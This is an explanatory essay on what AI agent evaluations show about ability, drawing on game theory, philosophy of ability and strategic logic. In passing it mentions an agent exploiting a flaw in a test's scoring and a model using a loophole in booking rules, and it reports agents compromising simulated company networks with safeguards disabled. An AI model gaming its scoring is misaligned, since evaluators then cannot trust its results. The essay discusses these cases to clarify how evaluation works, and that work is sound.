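# Judging what an AI agent can reliably achieve: observed runs and strategic ability

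## Runs, policies and strategies: what is observed and what is claimed

An AI agent is an AI model together with the software, tools and settings through which it acts. These let a language model, which only produces text on its own, run commands on a computer, edit files or book a flight. Developers and government institutes test an agent by giving it a task, usually several times, and infer from the results what it can do. The findings influence whether a company releases a model, whether a customer trusts it with work, and how much the operator of a computer network spends on keeping it out.

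In game theory and logic, by contrast, a party is able to bring something about if it has a strategy, meaning a complete plan of action, that succeeds whatever the other parties do. This definition concerns which strategies exist, whereas a test shows what one agent did on some occasions. An agent may therefore have a winning strategy available and never follow it, or it may pass every test with a strategy that a better opponent would defeat.

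### What an evaluator records

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines terms for this kind of test. A task has defined inputs and a criterion for success. A run, which the guide calls a "trial", is one attempt at the task from start to finish. The record of a run contains the agent's outputs, its tool calls and their results, and any reasoning it wrote down. Evaluators repeat runs because the same agent behaves differently from one to the next.

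The outcome of a run is the state it leaves the world in. An agent may end by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Someone must also decide which outcomes count as success, and that decision can be wrong. In one flight-booking problem, Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the booking rules. The test scored the run as a failure, although the model's solution would have left the customer better off.

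Anthropic points out that an evaluation result always reflects both the model and its harness, the software that passes the model's requests to the tools and returns the results. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ask evaluators to specify the system under test (its name, version and, where possible, architecture) and its operating conditions. These include the tools, the budget of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. Strictly speaking, changing any of these produces a different agent.

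### The two-door game

A small game is enough to define the remaining terms. A keeper locks one of two doors, left or right, and the agent tries one. The agent wins if the door it tries opens.

| | Agent tries left | Agent tries right |
|---|---|---|
| Keeper locks left | Agent loses | Agent wins |
| Keeper locks right | Agent wins | Agent loses |

The game has two versions. In the simultaneous version, the keeper and the agent choose at the same moment, without knowing each other's choice. In the keeper-first version, the keeper locks a door and the agent then tries one. The lock in this version is either visible to the agent or hidden from it. A run is one play of the game. For example, the keeper locks the right door, the agent tries the left door, and it opens. Each run starts afresh, and neither party remembers earlier ones.

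A history is everything that has happened in a run up to a given moment. In the simultaneous version, nothing has happened yet when the agent chooses, so the history is empty. In the keeper-first version, the agent chooses after one of two histories, "left locked" or "right locked".

The agent's policy is the rule it actually follows, which gives the probability of each action after each history. In the simultaneous version, one number describes the policy, such as a 0.7 probability of trying the left door. With a visible lock, the policy has two numbers, one for each history. A spectator sees only a series of lefts and rights, never these probabilities. The same is true of an agent built on a language model. Its policy results from the model's training, instructions, tools and settings, and nobody has written it down as a table.

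A strategy is any complete plan that says what to do after every possible history, whether or not an agent follows it. Wikipedia's *Strategy (game theory)* warns against confusing a strategy with a move. Trying the left door is a move. With a visible lock there are four strategies that leave nothing to chance:

- try left in either case
- try right in either case
- try the door without the lock
- try the door with the lock

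Anyone can write these four down without observing the agent. A strategy may also call for a random draw, such as a coin toss. A policy therefore has the same form as a strategy, but the agent actually acts on it.

Hiding the lock removes some of these plans. In *Playing to Learn, or to Keep Secret*, Tabatabaei and Jamroga (2023) state the usual requirement on strategies, which is that a party must make the same choice in situations it cannot tell apart. An agent that cannot see the lock cannot plan to try whichever door is unlocked, so only "try left", "try right" and random mixtures of the two remain. *How Good Is a Strategy in a Game With Nature?* (2020) represents simultaneous choice in the same way. To model two players each picking 0 or 1 at once, the paper has one pick first and hides that pick from the other. The agent therefore has the same strategies in the hidden-lock game as in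 the simultaneous game, although the timing of the moves differs.

A strategy profile consists of one strategy for each party. Together these fix the outcome, or its probabilities if someone randomises. Let the agent try left with probability *q*, and let the keeper independently lock left with probability *r*. The agent wins if it tries left while the right door is locked, or right while the left door is locked, so in the simultaneous version

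P(win) = *q*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *q*)*r*.

With *q* = 0.7 and *r* = 0.2, the agent's success rate against this keeper is 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62, or 62%. The rate may be different against another keeper, even if the agent's policy stays the same.

### Four claims behind the word "can"

Suppose someone has watched the agent play and says it can get through the doors. They may be making any of four claims.

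1. The agent got through once (the occurrence claim).
2. The agent's policy gets through with probability *p* in this setting, which includes this keeper (the rate claim).
3. Some strategy open to the agent gets through whatever the keeper does (the existence claim).
4. The agent's own policy gets through whatever the keeper does (the guarantee claim).

A strategy is "open" to the agent if the agent's possible actions and information allow it, whether or not the agent ever thinks of it. The agent's policy is one of these strategies, so the guarantee claim implies the existence claim. The converse does not hold, because the agent's policy may not be one of the strategies that succeed.

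Evaluators seldom state which claim they are making. Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that a score on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, is evidence of capability only under some theory of what being capable at the task means. Most evaluators leave that theory unstated and average the scores over all the items, which comes closest to a rate claim across many tasks.

An occurrence claim seems to need only one well-recorded run and a sound check of its outcome. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, had three such runs in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the Anthropic model completed "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concluded that the model was "at least capable of" attacking small, weakly defended company networks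 on its own, once it had access to them. This conclusion goes further than an occurrence claim because it covers a class of networks, while all three successes came from a single simulated network.

To support a rate claim, an evaluator needs many runs of the same agent under the same conditions, and some statistics. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, treat the success probability of a fixed agent on a fixed task as fixed but unknown. Outcomes vary from run to run while this probability stays the same, and the share of successful runs estimates it. Their model treats randomness in the environment, and in any user the agent deals with, as part of the set-up. In the two-door game, the set-up would also include the keeper's habits.

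It is easy to attribute a success rate to a model's name when it belongs only to the version tested. A later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. With only ten attempts per version, chance alone could also produce the gap between the two versions' rates. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, extends the point to elicitation, the search for prompts, tools and budgets that bring out a model's best performance. On this view, a capability claim that does not say how the testers elicited the performance applies only to one testing configuration.

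The same document often makes both occurrence claims and rate claims. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a security evaluator's report on an OpenAI model, says that the model solved 20 of 22 short challenges "at least once" and had an average success rate of 59% on another set of tests. The first figure would be the same even if the model had failed most of its attempts at each challenge. Anthropic's guide expresses the contrast as two questions, "Can we do this at all?" and "Can we still do this reliably?" Evaluators measure the first with pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, and the second with pass^k, the probability that all of them do.

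Checking an existence claim seems to require reasoning about the rules more than observing runs. With two doors, one can check each strategy against everything the keeper might do. Tabatabaei and Jamroga give the example of the claim that a driverless taxi can bring its passenger to the destination. In their logic, the claim is true if the taxi has a strategy that gets there whatever the other parties do, whether or not its software follows that strategy. Nobody has a complete list of the rules for a company's computer network, so evaluators fall back on elicitation. A success then shows that a plan worked against the defences in the test, which may be far from all the possible ones.

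The guarantee claim is the most demanding of the four because it covers opponents the agent has never met. Testers can disprove it by finding a keeper that beats the agent, but if they find none, there may still be one they did not try. Ruling that out seems to require a proof, or at least some knowledge of the policy beyond the record of its runs.

### Relying on an agent and guarding against one

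Readers of an evaluation report usually have a decision to make, and which claim matters depends on that decision. A shop that wants an agent to handle refunds learns little from the fact that the agent once handled one correctly. It needs to know how often the agent correctly handles the kind of request its own customers make. Some of those customers will lie to get money, so the shop would also like something close to a guarantee that the agent will handle refunds correctly even then.

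A bank that fears an agent as an attacker is in the keeper's position. One success in ten runs may be enough to worry it if an attacker can try ten times. The attacker may also build a better set-up than the evaluator had, so a low success rate in someone else's test offers the bank little reassurance.

A recent evaluation shows how much the claims can differ. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. The agents had to take administrative control of the network's research section, and AISI gave them only this objective. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 12. An infrastructure fault cut the other run short. The older GPT-5.6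 Sol failed in every run.

So the occurrence claim is beyond dispute, and the rate in that setting must be high. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the particular conditions of that setting. Automated protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI system responded to the intrusion. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally restrict the models. A misconfigured router also let the agents reach internal services that the designers had meant to shield. In the terms of the game, the keeper had locked up beforehand, left a gap by mistake, and was absent during the attack.

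Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had helped to review the network's design. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, wrote that the results are not "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization today" and do not show that a model could evade a capable security team. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, which quotes him, also reports his remark that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

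AISI asked readers to take its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). It expects that a better harness, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve the results. AISI is claiming only that the same models might do more with another set-up. This is weaker than an existence claim, because it leaves open whether any strategy would succeed against every defender.

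The two cautions are compatible, and they matter to different people. A company with weaker defences than Zero Energy and nobody watching its network is already close to the test conditions, so it has little reason to wait for a guarantee claim before making repairs. A security firm that wants to hire out GPT-6.2 Astra to probe any client's defences would need to know the success rate against networks with people defending them. It can't infer that rate from 12 successes out of 12 on an undefended network.

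## Whether a success shows an ability

Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempted attacks, and AISI concluded from this that it was "at least capable of" such attacks. Philosophers of language disagree about whether doing something shows an ability to do it, even though the inference seems obvious. Their dispute affects what evaluators can claim when they report a successful run.

Boylan (2021), in *Does Success Entail Ability?*, imagines a stranger who runs into the sea with a surfboard as a great wave rises, and who rides the wave to the shore. The stranger may be a great surfer or may be foolish and lucky. Boylan asks whether the ride alone means that the stranger was able to surf that wave. It does according to a principle he calls Success, which says that anyone who does a thing is able to do it. A competing idea is that ability requires control. Someone who says "I can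 surf that wave" before setting out is claiming more than some chance of staying on the board. People sometimes succeed by a fluke, without control, so the two ideas cannot both be true.

### One throw or throws in general

Mandelkern (2024), in *Chance, Ability, and Control*, narrows the dispute by using the standard distinction between specific and general abilities. A specific ability concerns one action at one time and place, such as hitting the bullseye at 3 pm today. A general ability concerns a type of action, such as hitting bullseyes. A poor player may hit the bullseye at 3 pm without having the general ability, and a good player may have the general ability but be too drunk to hit the bullseye at 3 pm. Mandelkern takes everyone to agree that one success does not show a general ability, so the disagreement is about whether it shows a specific one.

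Most claims in evaluation reports are general. "The agent can take over this network" would be of little use if it were true of only one run. But even if Success has no exceptions, a single successful run shows only that the agent could do the task on that run, from that starting state and against that defence.

Reports also contain specific claims, usually in the past tense, such as "the agent was able to reach the research section". Whether this means more than "the agent reached the research section" depends on what specific ability is.

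### The dart player who hits the board

Boylan gives two reasons for finding Success attractive. First, if a terrible dart player hits the bullseye by luck, it seems undeniable afterwards that the player was able to hit it on that throw, because it happened. Second, "I can't hit the bullseye on this shot, but I will" sounds absurd, so "can't" seems to imply "won't". In classical logic that implication is equivalent to Success, because if inability rules out doing something, anyone who does it must be able to.

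The best-known counterexample goes back to the philosopher Anthony Kenny, writing in 1976. A dart player is good enough never to miss the board but has no control over which half the dart lands in. Boylan turns the case into an argument about the next throw:

1. The player will hit the top half or the player will hit the bottom half.
2. If the player will hit the top half, then by Success the player can hit the top half on this throw.
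3. If the player will hit the bottom half, then by Success the player can hit the bottom half on this throw.
4. So the player can hit the top half on this throw, or can hit the bottom half on this throw.

The conclusion seems untrue, since this player can't pick out either half. The set-up guarantees the first premise and the logic is ordinary, which leaves Success as the problem. Boylan makes the result look worse by dividing the board into a million numbered regions. The dart will land in one of them, so Success implies that there is a particular tiny region the player can hit on this throw, which is very hard to believe.

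Santorio (2022) gives a shorter argument against Success in *Ability Modals as Causal Modals*. If Success were valid, it would be a truth of logic that if Maria will hit the target by sheer luck on this throw, she is able to hit it on this throw. Santorio thinks that sentence sounds awkward, and certainly not like a truth of logic.

### Boylan's answer: the past settles what the future leaves open

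Boylan lets claims about ability be neither true nor false so that he can keep both attractive observations and still reject Success. On his account, "she can do it" is true if at least one action open to her settles that she succeeds, and false if every action open to her settles that she fails. Otherwise it is indeterminate.

Three darts players illustrate the rule. Alice has mastered a shot that always hits the bullseye, so "I can hit the bullseye on this throw" is true when she says it. Carol is so unskilled that all her throws miss the board, so the sentence is false when she says it. Billy has some throws that would certainly miss the bullseye and others that might hit it, but none that would certainly hit it, so the sentence is indeterminate when he says it.

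Kenny's player is in Billy's position, because neither trying for the top half nor trying for the bottom half settles where the dart lands. The player may therefore hit the top half even though "the player can hit the top half" was not true beforehand, so the Success principle fails. But "can't" still implies "won't". If "she can't" is true, every action open to her leads to failure, and she has to take one of them. Past success also implies past ability, because the result of the attempt is settled once the dart has landed.

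Boylan's past-tense evidence is the weak point. Santorio suspects that it comes from grammar, because "was able to" often just reports that something happened. Boylan and Schultheis discuss the same effect in *Actuality Entailments and the Conditional Analysis*. They say that, on one prominent reading, "Luc was able to lift the suitcase last night" implies that he lifted it and takes for granted that he tried. If Santorio is right, the inference from "she hit it" to "she was able to hit it" is safe because the second sentence, on that reading, already includes the first. An evaluation report that says an agent "was able to" finish a task may then be claiming only that the agent finished it.

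### Mandelkern's answer: ability comes in chances

Mandelkern used to think that ability requires control. *Agentive Modals* (Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan, 2016) described a statement of ability as "a kind of hypothetical guarantee". Mandelkern has since changed his mind because of how people judge probabilities. His main example is Susie, a small child who hits the bullseye about once in a thousand throws and will throw a dart at 3 pm.

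1. The chance that Susie will be able to hit the bullseye at 3 pm is 0.1%.
2. Susie certainly has no real control over hitting the bullseye.
3. If ability required control, the chance that she will be able to hit it would therefore be zero.
4. So ability does not require control.

People who answer "0.1%" do not seem to be estimating the chance that Susie will hit the bullseye. Mandelkern supposes that there is only a 50% chance that she throws at all. The chance that she will hit the bullseye then falls to 0.05%, but the chance that she can hit it still seems to be 0.1%.

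Mandelkern also argues for a version of Success that applies to people who try and succeed. In all his cases, someone is at least as likely to be able to do a thing as to try and succeed. Success would explain this pattern, because whenever one statement implies another, the second is at least as probable as the first. He also uses probability to answer Kenny's examples. Kenny holds that if Alice is about to draw a card at random from a full deck, she can't draw a red card and can't draw a black one either. Mandelkern gives each ability a 50% chance, and thinks we hesitate to assert either because neither is probable enough.

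Mandelkern's first premise rests on his own intuitions and some informal polling. He admits that people also make systematic mistakes about probability, but answers that one can talk them out of the familiar fallacies, whereas he sees no way to persuade anyone to lower a probability from 0.1% to zero. Santorio's lottery example is harder for him to answer. If Ava has a ticket in a fair lottery, "Ava is able to win" sounds wrong, but so does "Ava is unable to win", which should be very probable on Mandelkern's view. He could point out that people are equally reluctant to assert that a ticket will lose, however small its chance of winning.

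Boylan could also try to explain the 0.1%. On his account, if Susie hits the bullseye, it will be true afterwards that she was able to. People asked about her chances may be estimating how likely that outcome is.

The two-door game shows how much the positions differ. In the simultaneous version, one agent had a 62% success rate against its keeper. The table gives the status, under each position, of the claim that this agent can get through on one particular run.

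| View of ability | Before the run | After the agent has got through |
|---|---|---|
| Ability requires control | False | False |
| Boylan | Neither true nor false | True |
| Mandelkern | True with probability 0.62 | True |

Mandelkern's figure depends on how one divides up the agent's options. In his example, Jim faces ten buttons and doesn't know which one, the only one that works, switches on an autopilot. His chance of switching it on is 10% if his option is "press a button", but 100% if each button counts as a separate option, because one of them would certainly work. The same happens with the doors. Some door will open, so if each door counts as a separate option, the agent is certain to be "able" to get through, whatever its policy.

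That reading doesn't help an evaluator who wants to know about the agent's skill. *Ability, control, and chance*, a post on the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz's blog, distinguishes a weak and a strong sense of "ability". Only the strong sense requires control, which depends on what the agent knows. In the hidden-lock version, the agent is able to open the unlocked door only in the weak sense, because it doesn't know which door that is. Logics of strategic ability require at least the strong sense, since the agent must have a strategy that works whatever the keeper does.

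### A conditional analysis for machine-learning models

Mandelkern's numbers match an old idea, which he traces to Hume, that being able to do something means you would succeed if you tried. Philosophers call this the conditional analysis. Its simple form has clear counterexamples. If the wires behind two lift buttons are crossed, Susie can reach the second floor, but only by trying for the third. Mandelkern and his co-authors therefore require only that some action is available to her that would get the result if she tried to do it.

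In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) adapt the conditional analysis to AI models. They begin with three requirements that any account of a model's capabilities should meet.

The more reliably a model does something, the stronger the evidence that it can do it. Harding and Sharadin imagine UNIFORM, a program that ignores its input and picks every token at random from its vocabulary. UNIFORM could give any answer that a language model gives, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it would produce a given ten-token answer only about once in 10<sup>47</sup> attempts. If one possible success were enough for ability, UNIFORM would be able to write every proof and computer program short enough for it to output. Harding and Sharadin conclude that it has very few abilities.

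Competence is the underlying capacity, and performance is what shows on a given occasion. An expert on Ming vases doesn't lose the ability to spot forgeries when someone dims the lights. Similarly, a model may fail with one prompt and succeed with another, although nothing inside it has changed. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) apply the distinction to both successes and failures, since a single test result doesn't establish that a capacity is present or absent. A child may fail a test of whether she understands other people's beliefs only because the wording of the question confused her.

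**Non-coincidence.** A model may succeed reliably without having the ability if it is doing something else that happens to give the right answers. The vase expert might have memorised every vase in the test. Harding and Sharadin cite a 2019 study by McCoy and colleagues of BERT, an early language model that scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Much of its success came from shortcuts, such as answering "yes" when the two sentences shared many words. Its performance fell on examples where the shortcuts gave the wrong answer.

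Harding and Sharadin's definition combines the three. A model is able to do a task if there are background conditions under which it reliably succeeds across the task's questions whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task. They call a model whose output is best explained this way "trying", but their account doesn't depend on whether models have intentions. The background conditions include the prompt, the sampling method and any software around the model. Harding and Sharadin thus ascribe abilities to the bare model, whereas the success rates in evaluation reports belong to whole agents. They allow that very complex scaffolding is better regarded as creating a new model.

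An evaluator can test whether an output is directed at a task by changing the input. The output should change when the evaluator alters something that matters to the task, and stay the same when the alteration doesn't matter. One example is the question "What is 23 + 34?", which a model answers correctly with 57 under three different instructions.

| Instruction before the question | Expected output if 23 becomes 24 | Expected output if "+" becomes "plus" | Directed at addition? |
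|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 57 | Yes |
| Output 57 whatever the question | 57 | 57 | No |
| Output a random number between 50 and 60 | A random number | A random number | No |

A model can pass this test and still get the sum wrong, because the test concerns only what the output is aimed at. Evaluators then discard every output that fails the test and count successes among the rest. Suppose a model faces 100 questions, refuses 60 of them, attempts 40 and answers 36 correctly. It succeeds on 36% of all the questions but on 90% of those it attempts, and evaluators judge its ability by the 90%. Harding and Sharadin warn against drawing conclusions when few attempts remain.

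Harding and Sharadin also discuss a case that their definition handles badly. A model might be trained so well that it never produces hate speech, whatever the prompt. The evaluator then has no attempts to count, and it may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, even though it seems natural to say that the training has removed the ability. They suggest borrowing the idea of available actions from Mandelkern and his co-authors, and measuring how available an action is by the probability that the model performs it.

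Kearl and Wallace, in *Agentive Modals and Agentive Modality*, object that conditional analyses in general take the ability to perform basic actions for granted. Where those analyses assume this ability, Harding and Sharadin's suggestion supplies only a probability of behaviour, which is what a rate claim was already about.

### Direction in a long run

An addition problem has one short answer, and we can easily say which changes to the question matter. Neither is true of a run in which an agent spends hours attacking a simulated network. Harding and Sharadin leave open what the right test is for systems that use language models as components.

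Their test requires the output to stay the same after an irrelevant change. Almost every long run would fail if the evaluator applied this literally, because an agent rarely repeats hundreds of steps exactly, even from the same starting point. The evaluator would have to compare something coarser, such as the final state of the network or the order in which the agent reached certain machines. Each comparison also needs several new runs, since a single difference may be due to chance.

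It is also not always clear which changes are irrelevant. Moving the target file to another machine matters to the task. Renaming a machine can matter too, even though it seems irrelevant, because a name like "backup" gives an intruder a useful hint. Harding and Sharadin concede a similar problem for short tasks such as translation, where almost any change to the input matters.

A long run may also have several aims, as when an agent works on the assigned task for most of the run and then tries to exploit a flaw in the scoring. When Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the booking rules, its actions were aimed at helping the customer, though perhaps not at the task as the test's designers understood it. Whether such a run counts as an attempt at the task depends on how broadly the evaluator describes the task.

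Harding and Sharadin expect that evaluators will sometimes have to look inside the model. Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish three levels of evidence: what a model does, what information its internal activity encodes, and whether the model uses that information. They find that evidence at the two internal levels is mostly absent for agents.

Evaluators can still use the perturbation test on long runs for the narrower purpose of ruling out one explanation at a time. If they suspect that an agent has memorised a published solution to a hacking exercise, they can change the passwords and the location of the weakness, then run the agent again. An agent that still succeeds was not just repeating the solution. The result doesn't show what the whole run was directed at, but it rules out the explanation that would most weaken the claim that the success shows an ability.

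### How reliable is reliable enough

The definition uses the word "reliably" without giving a number. Harding and Sharadin hold that the threshold depends on the capability. They note that for hate speech, a single situation in which the model produces it may be cause for concern. This leaves the choice of threshold to whoever uses the finding, and researchers choose very different numbers.

Two papers on language-model reasoning set different thresholds for ability. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) counts a question as within a model's range if the model's chance of answering it correctly in one attempt exceeds a small threshold, typically between 0.1% and 1%. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) treats success as practically impossible below about 2.3%, roughly the highest success rate that is still plausible after 128 failed attempts. It also sets a higher threshold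 for reliable capability, to exclude "lucky guesses". A model that solves a problem in 1.5% of its attempts therefore meets the first paper's standard for ability but not the second's.

Thresholds of this kind deal with UNIFORM but not the memorised vases, because a model that has seen the answers may succeed every time. Even a threshold of 100% would not replace the test of what the model's output is directed at.

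"Reliably" can also mean either succeeding on most tasks or succeeding on most attempts at each task. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) illustrates the difference with an invented model that attempts ten tasks four times each. At first it solves nine tasks on every attempt and the tenth on none. The paper then considers two ways the model could get worse. It could solve six tasks every time and the other four never, which the paper describes as a loss of capability. Or it could still solve nine tasks on some attempts, but none of them on all four attempts. The paper describes this as a loss of reliability, since the model "can still do" the nine tasks. If those nine tasks yield 24 successes in the 40 attempts, the overall success rate is 60% in both cases.

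Under that use of "can", one success in four attempts is proof of ability, much as it would be under Success. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) instead uses "capability" in the general sense, to mean a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test items, which no single result can establish. Two evaluators could therefore agree on what happened in the same 40 runs and still disagree about what the model can do.

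Different readers may need different answers. A success rate of 1.5% would be useless to a shop that wants its refunds handled, but it would give an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts on a bank a 78% chance of getting in at least once.

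## Ability in the logic of strategies

Logicians who study strategic ability ask whether an agent has a plan that succeeds in every possible case, so they don't need a threshold for reliability.

The standard language for such questions is alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman set out in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (2002) for checking computer systems. Earlier temporal logics suited closed systems, whose behaviour depends only on their own state. With these, engineers could ask whether every possible course of events meets a requirement, or whether at least one does. An open system's behaviour also depends on its surroundings, which raises the further question of whether the system can choose its actions so that the requirement holds whatever its surroundings do.

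In one of their examples, several processors share a memory. Engineers had required that it always be possible for processor *a* to read and write eventually. That requirement holds even if *a* gets access only when all the other processors cooperate. In ATL, engineers can require that *a* be able to get access whatever the others do. Alur and colleagues call the first property "collaborative possibility" and the second "adversarial possibility". A successful test run establishes only collaborative possibility, since it shows only that some combination of behaviour by all the parties leads to success.

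### Game structures, strategies and outcomes

An ATL formula is true or false at a state of a game structure. A game structure has five parts:

- the players
- a finite set of states
- a list of the facts that are true in each state
- the moves open to each player in each state
- a transition function, which gives the next state for every combination of moves

All players move at the same time. A game with turns is the special case in which only one player at a time has more than one move to choose from.

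The simultaneous version of the two-door game needs three states, *start*, *won* and *lost*. Two of the four combinations of moves lead from *start* to *won*, and the other two lead to *lost*. The keeper-first version adds two states, *left locked* and *right locked*. The keeper chooses between them at *start*, and the agent then tries a door.

In the original logic, a course of events never ends, so the game stays in *won* or *lost* forever. Test runs do end, and a newer variant of the logic allows for this by marking some states as final. In *ATL\*AS*, Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli (2025) found that formulas are also much faster to check in this variant.

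In ATL, a history is the sequence of states up to and including the present one. A strategy is a deterministic function that picks one available move for each history.

Given a strategy for each member of a group *A*, the outcome set contains every course of events in which the members of *A* follow their strategies and everyone else makes any available move at each step. If the agent adopts "try left" in the simultaneous version, the outcome set contains two courses of events, one from *start* to *won* and one from *start* to *lost*.

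The central clause of the logic uses these outcome sets:

⟨⟨*A*⟩⟩ψ is true at a state if the members of *A* have strategies such that ψ holds on every course of events in the outcome set from that state.

The goal ψ contains an operator for time. X means "at the next step", F "at some point", G "always", and φ₁ U φ₂ means that φ₁ holds until φ₂ does. The formula ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩ F win is therefore true if the agent has a strategy that leads to a win on every path.

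The order of "some strategy" and "every path" matters. Because "some strategy" comes first, an agent with ability in this sense could announce its whole strategy beforehand and still succeed. Alur and colleagues explain this as a contest between a protagonist and an antagonist. In each round the protagonist chooses moves for the group *A*, and the antagonist then chooses moves for everyone else.

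### Neither party can force the result

In the simultaneous version, ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩ F win is false because "try left" fails if the keeper locks left, and "try right" fails if the keeper locks right. The formula ⟨⟨keeper⟩⟩ G ¬win, where ¬ means "not", is also false, because whichever door the keeper locks, the agent may try the other. Together they can ensure either outcome, so ⟨⟨agent, keeper⟩⟩ F win and ⟨⟨agent, keeper⟩⟩ G ¬win are both true.

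Alur and colleagues use an abstract game of this form to make the general point that if one side can enforce a result, the other cannot avoid it. But when players move simultaneously, one side may be unable to avoid a result even though the other cannot enforce it. In games where players take turns and see everything, one side always has a winning strategy.

The gap matters to anyone who defends a network. A proof that no single plan of attack succeeds against every possible defence would not imply that the defender has a defence that stops every attack.

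Two games can even allow the same sequences of events and still give the players different abilities. In another example from the same paper, a process sets a variable *x* to true or false, and the environment sets a second variable *y*. In one game the environment has to choose *y* without knowing the new value of *x*, while in the other it can choose *y* in response to that value. The same sequences of values can occur in both games, but only the second gives the environment a strategy that keeps *x* and *y* equal at all times.

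Whether an agent can reach a goal also depends on what one assumes about the other party's behaviour. Alur and colleagues describe a train that asks a controller for permission to enter a crossing. The controller may grant the request, deny it or put off the decision. The train has no strategy that guarantees it will eventually enter, because the controller can refuse for ever. If one assumes that a controller who receives infinitely many requests grants infinitely many of them, the train can get in by asking again after each refusal. Assuming only that the controller eventually answers every standing request is not enough, because the controller can deny every one.

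### What the agent sees and remembers

When the agent can see the lock, ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩ F win is true at *start*. The strategy "try the door without the lock" has two paths in its outcome set, one through *left locked* and one through *right locked*, and both end in a win.

To hide the lock, logicians add a relation that links states an agent cannot tell apart, here *left locked* and *right locked*. The agent can then use only uniform strategies, which prescribe the same move in linked states. The two uniform strategies are "try left" and "try right", and each loses to one of the keeper's moves, so the formula becomes false at *start*. Each linked state still has a winning move, but the two moves differ, and a uniform strategy can contain only one of them.

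Suppose the keeper has locked the left door and the agent is about to choose. Logicians disagree about whether the agent has the ability to win. Kurpiewski, Michalczyk and colleagues (2025) set out both positions in *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight*. Objective ability requires a uniform strategy that works from the actual state, such as "try right" in this case. Subjective ability requires a strategy that works from every state the agent considers possible, which the agent lacks here.

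Memory can make up for missing information. Suppose the lock stays hidden but the agent may keep trying, and after each failed attempt it faces the same two doors. An agent without memory must make the same choice whenever the situation looks the same, so it keeps trying the same door. An agent that remembers its first attempt can try left and then right, which always works.

| Version of the game | Can the agent enforce a win from the start? | Reason |
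|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous choice | No | Each door loses to one of the keeper's moves |
| Visible lock | Yes | Try the door without the lock |
| Hidden lock, one attempt | No | The two cases need different moves |
| Hidden lock, repeated attempts, no memory | No | The agent repeats its first choice |
| Hidden lock, repeated attempts, memory | Yes | Try left, then right |

The last two verdicts depend only on the agent's memory, since the doors, the lock and the permitted moves are the same. Similarly, an agent that keeps notes during a run may have a winning strategy that the same model would lack without notes.

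With full information, memory makes no difference to basic ATL, but it does matter in the extended logic ATL\*. There, a single strategy may have to achieve several temporal goals, such as "visit the left room at some point and visit the right room at some point". If both rooms open off the same corridor, an agent without memory will enter the same room every time it returns to the corridor.

In *Making Agents' Abilities Explicit*, Zhang, Song and Chen (2018) object that when a formula concerns what group *A* can do with partial information and no memory, the usual definitions still let the other players act as if they saw and remembered everything. Their example is a set of self-driving cars that all have limited sight. If some of the cars can reach a goal against all-seeing opponents, they can also reach it against the real ones, but if they cannot, the failure may be due only to powers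 that the other cars do not have. They propose instead to give every player fixed limits in the model, which apply whichever side of the formula the player is on.

The standard definition requires an agent to succeed against unrestricted opponents. An evaluator can therefore apply a proof of success to real opponents too, but an agent that provably cannot meet this standard may still succeed against them.

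### How hard the verdicts are to compute

A person can work out the two-door example by hand. For larger games, researchers use model checking, in which a program takes a game structure and a formula and finds the states where the formula is true.

For basic ATL with full information, the program works backwards from the goal. In the visible-lock game it checks ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩ F win as follows:

1. Begin with the set of states where the agent has won, which contains only *won*.
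2. Add any state in which the agent has a move that leads into the set whatever the keeper does. *Left locked* joins because the agent can try right, and *right locked* joins because the agent can try left.
3. Repeat. *Start* joins, since both of the keeper's moves lead to states already in the set.
4. Stop when there is nothing to add. *Start* is in the set, so the formula is true there.

In the simultaneous game, the program stops after its first pass because each of the agent's moves can fail to lead from *start* to *won*, depending on what the keeper does.

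Alur and colleagues prove that this takes time proportional to *m* × ℓ, where *m* is the number of transitions in the game and ℓ is the length of the formula. They warn that the number of states, and therefore *m*, usually grows exponentially with the size of the system's description. For example, a system with 30 on-off settings can have more than a billion states.

The same procedure gives the wrong answer when the lock is hidden. It would add *left locked* because of one move and *right locked* because of another, even though no uniform strategy contains both moves. A correct program has to consider whole strategies, and their number grows exponentially. An agent that can tell *n* situations apart, with two moves in each, has 2<sup>*n*</sup> memoryless strategies.

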